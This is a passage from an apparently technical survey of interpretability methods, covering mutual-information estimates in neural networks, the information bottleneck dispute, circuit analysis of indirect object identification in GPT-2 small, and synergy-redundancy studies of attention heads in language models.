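The most common way to get an informative number is binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and records only which interval an activation falls into. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) uses a single tanh neuron that also conveniently shows the effect of bin width. The neuron has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and learns to separate 3 from the others. During training its weight w grows while its bias stays near −2.3w, so its output is about tanh(w(x − 2.3)).

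At w = 0.5 the four outputs are −0.990, −0.929, −0.572 and 0.336. With bins of width 0.1 starting at −1, the first two outputs share a bin. The bin probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits. The table repeats this calculation for other weights and bin widths.

| Weight w | Bins of width 1 | Bins of width 0.1 | Bins of width 0.001 | No bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 2 | 2 |
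| 0.1 | 0.811 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 2 |

With the widest bins, the measured information stays constant during training. With bins of 0.1 it rises and then falls, and with the narrowest bins it only falls, starting later. The true value is 2 bits throughout. The binned values reflect how tightly the outputs cluster at the scale of the bins, and Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binning measures this clustering in general.

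### Noise, Gaussian formulas and trained classifiers

Adding random noise Z to the activations also makes the information finite, because nearby activations become hard to tell apart. I(X;T+Z) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters of activations. For the same neuron, Goldfeld and colleagues found that with a little noise, the information falls in two steps as the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 merge. With more noise, these three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rises.

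Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside the network during training, so their measurements describe what later layers receive. If a researcher adds noise only when measuring, later layers still receive the exact activations, and the measurement describes a different network from the one that was run. Low levels of noise did little harm. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, and 2,200 with a level of 0.5. Estimation is still difficult with noise. In one case, 4 billion samples were needed in theory, but the researchers used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

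A third approach assumes that the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution. For two such variables the mutual information depends only on their correlation ρ:

I(X;T) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

If X and T are jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.9 gives 1.2 bits of mutual information. If they are not, the Gaussian formula measures only the strength of their linear relationship. For example, let X be continuous and symmetric around zero, and let T = X². The correlation is 0, so the formula gives 0 bits, although X determines T completely and the true mutual information is infinite.

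Finally, one can train a classifier to predict a label Y from the activations T. Its average log loss on new data, in bits, is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty H(Y|T), so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(T;Y). A better classifier may raise this lower bound. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that among other trained estimators, one popular type cannot give estimates above log N, where N is the number of examples processed together, and another has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the true information.

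### The information bottleneck dispute

These problems were at the centre of a long dispute over the information bottleneck. In 1999 Tishby and colleagues proposed that a good representation T should keep information about the target and discard the rest of the input, which they expressed as minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets the balance. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks do something like this during training. They trained a small tanh network on all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, divided each neuron's range into 30 bins, and plotted both quantities for every layer. In a first phase I(T;Y) rose, and in a second, longer phase I(X;T) fell. They suggested that this compression explains why deep networks generalise, that is, why they work on new inputs.

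Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression came from tanh. As the weights grow, tanh outputs cluster near −1 and 1 and fall into the same bins. Using 100 bins, they found no compression in networks with ReLU, which has no upper limit, yet these networks still generalised. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still found no compression.

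The degeneracy result weakens both sides' arguments. On 4,096 discrete inputs, the true I(X;T) in a tanh network is 12 bits throughout training, so the changes in the plots could not be changes in mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the original network with noise added inside it and found that the information did fall, as inputs of the same class clustered together. When they added a penalty that kept the neurons from saturating, the compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98 percent instead of 97. Without the penalty, the test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two layers kept compressing. This is evidence against the idea that compression makes a network generalise. But saturation isn't the only cause of compression, contrary to what Saxe and colleagues had thought, because a network with no nonlinearity also compressed.

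Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the matter by removing the need to estimate mutual information. They rounded the activations to 8 bits during training, so that each neuron had at most 256 possible values and any information lost to rounding was also lost to later layers. For the 12-bit task, they could then calculate the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer compressed with tanh, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had claimed, but no hidden layer did with ReLU, which agreed with Saxe and colleagues. On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with a layer of only two neurons compressed slightly but reached only about 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95 percent and, except in the last layer, lost almost no information that the analysis could detect.

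### Where the dispute stands

In the most careful recent test, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, which keeps the mutual information finite. The number of samples, N, still limits the analysis. A layer of d such neurons has 2ᵈ possible states. When there are far more states than samples, nearly every sample has its own state, and the estimate levels off at log₂ N whatever the true value. By their criterion, 10,000 test images are enough for only about ten neurons.

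Within these limits, most of the networks compressed by at least 25 percent from their peak, but compression had no consistent relation to accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger compared the two in 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. In 12 of them, networks that kept more information about the input were significantly more accurate, though two of these combinations involved layers too wide for reliable estimates. In four, networks that kept less were more accurate. They suggest this is because a layer can compress by losing information that the task requires as well as by discarding irrelevant detail.

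They also criticise Lorenzen and colleagues because eight neurons with 8 bits each have about 10¹⁹ possible states, far too many to sample. This objection is fair for the experiment on handwritten digits, where the images are a sample from a much larger population. It is weaker for the 12-bit task, because the dataset contains every possible input and so nothing has to be estimated.

Theory gives the compression hypothesis some support. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it grows as

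√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and I(φ;S) is the information that the layers up to T have absorbed from the training set S. The first term is what T retains about the input beyond the label. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that reducing it is one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way". For a tanh network with finitely many inputs, this term is again a constant, so it cannot explain why one trained network generalises better than another.

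Other researchers have replaced I(X;T) with a different quantity. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested five activation functions. They found compression only for tanh when they used the standard binned measure, but for all five when they used a measure based on synergy. Their synergy score is an average of synergy minus redundancy over the input features, so a fall in their measure doesn't show that I(X;T) fell, and the result supports a new hypothesis rather than the one from 2017.

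Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report the two phases in language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, though a model with 1 billion did not compress much in the second phase. They compare the direction of each activation vector, but not its length, with 100 random reference directions and measure how much the result reveals about the current token or the last few tokens. The pattern was the same with 50 reference directions and on other text. Across 47 models, the ratio of output to input information correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52.

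This regularity is real, but it concerns coarse directions and short stretches of text. It doesn't show that the models have lost the rest of the input, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the transformer's residual connections tend to inhibit compression.

Whether a network compresses thus depends on its architecture and on the measure, and nobody has established that compression causes generalisation.

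### Usable information

Another response to the degeneracy is to ask how much information an observer with limited computing power could extract. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, a message encrypted with a publicly known key has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but any reader with realistic computing power could extract almost none of that information.

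They define usable information, also called V-information, relative to a set V of prediction rules that the observer may use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest when it has no input. Then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of the variance in Y that a linear regression explains.

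Usable information need not be the same in both directions, and computation can increase it. For example, the two input bits of an XOR gate jointly carry 1 bit about its output. An observer limited to logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, can do no better than assign a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is 0. If a hidden layer calculates the XOR and stores it in one neuron, that layer contains 1 bit of usable information. Ordinary mutual information can never increase from one layer to the next, so it cannot show this gain, which is the layer's main effect.

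If V is simple enough, one can also estimate usable information reliably from a moderate number of samples. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the definition to several sources, so one can measure how much usable information a layer adds beyond a baseline the observer already has, such as the input.

A recent study shows how much the observer, in this case a decoder, matters. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. Among layers that combine neighbouring positions, the decoder recovered almost all the variance at the first and only 10 to 40 percent at the last in seven of the networks. Larger decoders recovered more wherever the layer was a real bottleneck. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore treat their figures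 as lower bounds and say that they are not Shannon information.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training data. It separates the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the part that looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator counts almost entirely as random, although a short program produces it.

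Usable information is still relative to an outside observer. A network's later layers may be able to extract more information than a linear classifier can, or may not use the information the classifier extracts.

### Consequences for information decomposition

The choice of variable, noise and observer also affects a PID, because every part of it is calculated from mutual informations or from the same probabilities. For example, suppose the sources are two copies of the tanh neuron above, one with w = 0.1 and the other with w = 0.5, and the target is the input. With bins of width 0.001, each neuron carries 2 bits, all of them redundant. With bins of width 0.1, the first carries 2 bits and the second 1.5, so 1.5 bits are redundant and 0.5 are unique to the first. With bins of width 1, both carry the same 0.811 bits, all of them redundant. All three definitions of redundancy described earlier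 agree on these values.

The bin width, the noise level and the observer's prediction rules are therefore part of the granularity of an analysis, just as much as the choice between neurons and heads. A claim that one unit carries information that another lacks is incomplete without them.

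## How circuit analysis works

Circuit analysis looks for the components that produce a particular behaviour, mainly by intervening on the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this kind of work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The standard example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

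### The task, the metric and the graph

Circuit analysis starts with a behaviour that is narrow enough to measure. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

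Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the correct name is about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the other. The metric excludes all other words, so it measures how the model chooses between the two names but not why it expects a name at all.

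The next step is to draw the computational graph. Its nodes are the components, and an edge connects two components if the output of one feeds directly into the other. The residual stream gives every component an edge to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. The aim is to find a small part of this graph that can do the task when the rest is ablated.

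### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with another value. The simplest choice is zero, but later components may depend on the usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results. They instead used the component's average output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, none repeated. These averages preserve the grammar and the information that a name comes next, but remove the information about which name is repeated. The choice of replacement value therefore affects which components count as part of the circuit.

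Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a second, "corrupted" input that differs slightly from the clean one and has a different correct answer. It works in two directions. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows whether the behaviour returns. A common score for denoising is the share of the difference that it restores:

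recovery = [M(patched) − M(corrupted)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)],

where M is the metric. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

Patching a head's whole output measures its total effect, including its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect. It changes the head's input to one target and keeps the outputs of the other heads in between fixed.

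### Tracing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model identifies the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They looked for the heads that do this by working backwards from the output.

Path patching showed that three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the logit difference the most. At the final word, "to", these name-mover heads attend mostly to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59. They also seem to copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues multiplied the encoding of a name by the matrices that determine what the head writes. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that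 this protects the model from being confidently wrong.

The name movers attend to Mary rather than John because of four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (the S stands for subject). These heads attend from the final word to the second "John" and write into the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this contribution, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to Mary. The S-inhibition heads signal both which name is repeated and where it first occurred, and the position signal has the larger effect.

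Earlier heads detect the repetition in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, which record at "went" that the word before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" can then attend to "went" because it followed the first "John". Induction heads usually help to predict that the same word will follow again, but here their output indicates where the first "John" was. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four induction heads in layers 5 and 6, early enough for the S-inhibition heads to use their output.

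To confirm where the position signal comes from, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position these outputs indicated had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect, so the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on the name's position.

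Finally, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to check that they had not missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over their role. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two had copied both names equally and two had copied "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups arose because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

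The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
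| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Copy the name they attend to, usually Mary |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs normally, and F(M) the average for the whole model.

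Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's score. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete explanation.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

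|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. If the circuit leaves out a backup, removing the main heads will cripple the circuit but not the model. There are too many subsets to try them all. The IOI circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst subset, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something that the model can use.

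Minimality requires every component to contribute. For each head v there has to be some subset K such that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Removing the heads in K first can reveal the effect of backup heads. Every head passed the test, though for some the effect was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues also tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 percent. They admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

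These tests check which components belong to the circuit. They are weaker evidence for the functions in the table, because a circuit can produce the right output even if the description of its intermediate steps is wrong. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) therefore require each step of a proposed algorithm to match the corresponding step in the network, both separately and in sequence. Errors add up across the sequence, so if each of ten steps is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, the whole algorithm can be wrong on up to half of them. Palumbo and colleagues applied their tests to a known account of modular addition and to a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with five variables can be true.

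A single head may also have several functions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of each head and MLP into independent directions and trained a mask to find the few that the task requires. They conclude that even the name-mover heads combine several overlapping subfunctions.

### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search for components, but not the work of interpreting them. Barez and colleagues describe three main approaches, one of which is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). ACDC starts at the output and patches one edge at a time, deleting the edge if the metric changes by less than a threshold. It requires a separate run of the model for every edge it tests.

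Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the metric M is to each activation:

score(edge) ≈ (∂M/∂h) × (h_clean − h_corrupted).

This assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation h. A refinement called EAP-IG (integrated gradients) averages the sensitivity over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

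The third approach treats the search as an optimisation problem. Each edge gets an adjustable mask, and gradient descent turns off as many edges as possible while preserving the behaviour. This usually finds smaller circuits, but the result depends on the random starting point and the training settings.

These methods work on much larger models than GPT-2 small, but their results are hard to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and a second attribution method to six tasks in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. Under EAP-IG, these shared components made up a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit when the units were heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9 percent when the units were neurons.

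The coarse circuits were consistent partly because they were much the same for every task. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

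A higher faithfulness score doesn't reliably indicate a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some comparisons, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed worse on new prompts.

### Circuits of learned features

A whole MLP does many things, so a newer approach first trains a replacement for the MLPs with more interpretable units. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

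Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, substitutes cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and keeps the model's own attention heads. For a single prompt, it then draws a graph of the active features and how strongly each affects the others. The direct effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = zₛ Σ rₜ · Jₗwₛₗ, summed over the layers l between them.

Here zₛ is the activation of the source, wₛₗ is the vector the source writes at layer l per unit of activation, and rₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix Jₗ describes how the written vector reaches the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Circuit Tracer holds the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed at their values for this prompt, which makes the calculation linear.

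The graph can show that a feature for one concept activates a feature for another, which is easier to understand than an edge between two whole MLPs. But because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not explain why the heads attend where they do. For IOI, it would omit an important part of the mechanism, since the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing attention. Barez and colleagues add that transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and that researchers still have to prune or group the nodes before they can read a graph. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of learned features also fail to be both consistent and specific.

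Feature graphs describe one prompt, whereas the IOI circuit is meant to describe a whole task. Researchers have also adapted EAP-IG to single prompts, which suits ordinary user requests because the relevant computation may differ widely between them. By late 2026 the field had fast methods for both kinds of circuit, but no method had become the standard. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

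### Why removing one component at a time misleads

Most search methods rank components by the effect of changing each one alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses three simple arrangements to show what this misses. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component combines them with AND, OR or addition. The table gives the effect as a share of the full difference between the two runs.

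| Arrangement | Noise one | Noise both | Denoise one | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OR | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR arrangement), noising just one has no effect, so both look irrelevant. When the behaviour needs both (an AND arrangement), noising either one removes it, so each looks responsible for the whole effect. Denoising one component at a time misses both components of an AND and makes each component of an OR look responsible for the whole effect.

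Different search methods make different mistakes here. If ACDC tests A₁ first in the OR arrangement, removing it has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. A₂ is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests A₂ first, it keeps A₁ instead, and in either case the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

Plain EAP can miss both components. Suppose the OR has the form min(1, A₁ + A₂). In the clean run the sum is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either component doesn't affect the output and both scores are zero. If both components rise together from 0 to 1, the output's sensitivity to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients average over the whole path, which gives each component a score of 0.5.

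Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend searching for edges by both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising probably belong to an AND, those found only by denoising probably belong to an OR, and those found by both probably belong to an addition. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the ORs almost always combined heads with the same function, while the ANDs usually combined heads with different functions. This fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The labels are less certain than the reasoning behind them, because the method will mislabel additions as ANDs or ORs if one search returns far more edges than the other. The combined circuits were no more faithful than the usual ones, although removing them from the model did more damage.

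Backup heads are harder to detect than the inputs to an ordinary OR. Both inputs to an OR are active in a normal run, so a researcher can see them even if ablating one has no effect, but some backup name movers do something else until the name movers are ablated. Ablating the name movers has almost no effect because the rest of the model can compensate, not because they are unimportant. Path patching shows that they have some of the largest direct effects on the output.

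Testing larger groups would solve the problem in principle. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but about 528 million pairs of edges. Even testing every pair would not be enough for IOI, because its three name mover heads have eight backups.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search might return more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible subnetwork by itself and recorded which ones still gave the right output on all the test data.

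They found 85 such circuits. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates so that every gate matched its neuron's activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

XOR has several equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues also started from hypotheses, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate values. They tested these groups by replacing their activations with activations from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, each with several different mappings, for a total of 159.

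The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

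These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four different inputs apart from added noise, so many explanations can easily fit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on standard language tasks. They required a circuit to work with all edges outside it set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

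For IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100 percent accurate. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges in either circuit. Twenty searches produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6 percent that together used 7,382 edges but had only 11 in common. Other tasks and methods gave similar results. Chen, Jin and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC by changing the order in which it tested heads, and from EAP by changing only the names in the prompts.

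Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a network performs a task through many largely separate mechanisms, all active in normal operation. Their theoretical argument is that there are so many possible subgraphs that many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same output, and small discrepancies don't change the answer as long as the correct one leads by a sufficient margin.

Their results show that a faithful set of edges need not be unique, but they are weaker evidence that the mechanisms are separate. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected for random sets of those sizes. All twenty circuits share 11 edges, whereas twenty random sets of the average size would almost certainly share none, and the model reached more than 90 percent accuracy with those 11 edges alone. Removing the first circuit also reduced accuracy to 46 percent,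 although nearly all of the second remained. If the two were independent alternatives, the model should still work with either one removed.

Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced the common core to three edges with 86.7 percent accuracy: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Without these edges, the circuits they had found averaged only 52.3 percent accuracy. But when they split IOI into two tasks, according to whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, they found good circuits for each that avoided all three edges, so neither task alone requires the core.

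Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, normally works against the correct answer. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it probably attends equally to every word and lowers each name's score once per occurrence. John's score would then fall further than the other name's because John occurs twice. If so, the three edges solve the task differently from the intact model, and some of the variety that Chen, Jin and colleagues found may come from setting everything else to zero.

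The number of acceptable circuits also depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran a mask-based method on IOI with two objectives. When the circuits only had to get the task right, the least similar pair shared 6 percent of their edges. When they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34 percent. Stricter tests thus rule out many alternatives, though not all.

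### Prediction and control instead of uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit a network. On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. In physics, likewise, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

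This standard is reasonable but more demanding than it sounds. The two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, whereas two circuits may match only on the inputs and interventions that researchers used to find them. The circuits can still imply different predictions about which edges can be cut without harm, or how the model will respond to an unusual prompt. Researchers can test these differences, so non-uniqueness is partly a sign that the tests so far have been too easy.

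How much it matters that a behaviour may have other routes through the network depends on the purpose. One effective intervention is enough to change which name a model chooses, even if several others would also work. But ensuring that a model can no longer do something requires knowing that no other route remains, and finding a single faithful circuit cannot establish that.

### Which inputs a circuit covers

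A well-tested circuit supports the claim that, on a given distribution of prompts and with a given replacement for everything outside the circuit, its components are enough to reproduce most of the model's score on a given metric, and removing them does more harm than removing similar components at random. Tests of individual heads can also support claims about what those heads do, as they did for the name movers.

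A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created variants of four tasks, including IOI, by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of circuits, each worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In a task of recalling which object is in which box, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object, where 1 matches the full model, but 0.27 on the eighth.

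A circuit can score well on a varied dataset and still have this problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems, they found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found using only box problems scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of these two. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter for each one before searching for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

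Identifying a circuit also reveals little about the components outside it, which still contribute while it runs. In the IOI experiments, the MLPs were never ablated during the search. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the later ones were ablated together. The ablated heads still supplied their average outputs, which carried information about the grammar and the fact that a name was due. The 26 heads therefore explain most of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in these sentences, but they depend on the rest of the network to do so.

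## What whole-network measures have found in language models

Whole-network studies record many components while a model does a variety of things and look for statistical patterns in their activity, whereas circuit analysis starts with one narrow behaviour. In the most developed study of this kind, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (January 2026) found that attention heads in the middle layers of language models interact mostly synergistically, while heads in the early and late layers interact mostly redundantly. They call the synergistic heads the "synergistic core" and report that disabling them does more damage than disabling other heads.

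The method comes from neuroscience. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi and colleagues decomposed the interactions between human brain regions. They found redundancy mainly in the regions that handle sensation and movement, and synergy across the networks that support complex thought. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the analysis with attention heads in place of brain regions.

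### From prompts to a rank

The researchers used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking, and emotional understanding. One task was to correct "He go to school every day", and another was to write a poem about a journey through a desert. The model generated a 100-token response to each prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector, producing a series of 100 numbers for each head in each response.

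They then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to pairs of heads, with one generated token as the time step. As described earlier, the S → S part measures synergy and the R → R part measures redundancy. They averaged each head's two scores over all the pairs it belongs to, and combined them into a synergy-redundancy rank, which is high for heads with a lot of synergy relative to their redundancy. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which has a mixture-of-experts design, they ranked experts instead of heads.

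Heads are ranked relative to each other, so some will rank highest in any network, even one with very little synergy. The finding is about where the top-ranked heads are in the network.

### A core in the middle layers

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the top-ranked heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and DeepSeek's experts showed the same pattern. Networks with random parameters did not show it, and in Pythia-1B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, it developed as training went on. Networks therefore learn the pattern rather than getting it from their architecture alone.

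Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the scores as links in a network of heads. The redundancy network was modular, with few links between its clusters, while the synergy network was efficient, with short paths between most heads. Brain networks show the same contrast, so the researchers predict that disturbing the synergistic core of a human brain should make it harder for the person to apply a learned rule to a new situation, but should not affect their performance on the task where they learned it.

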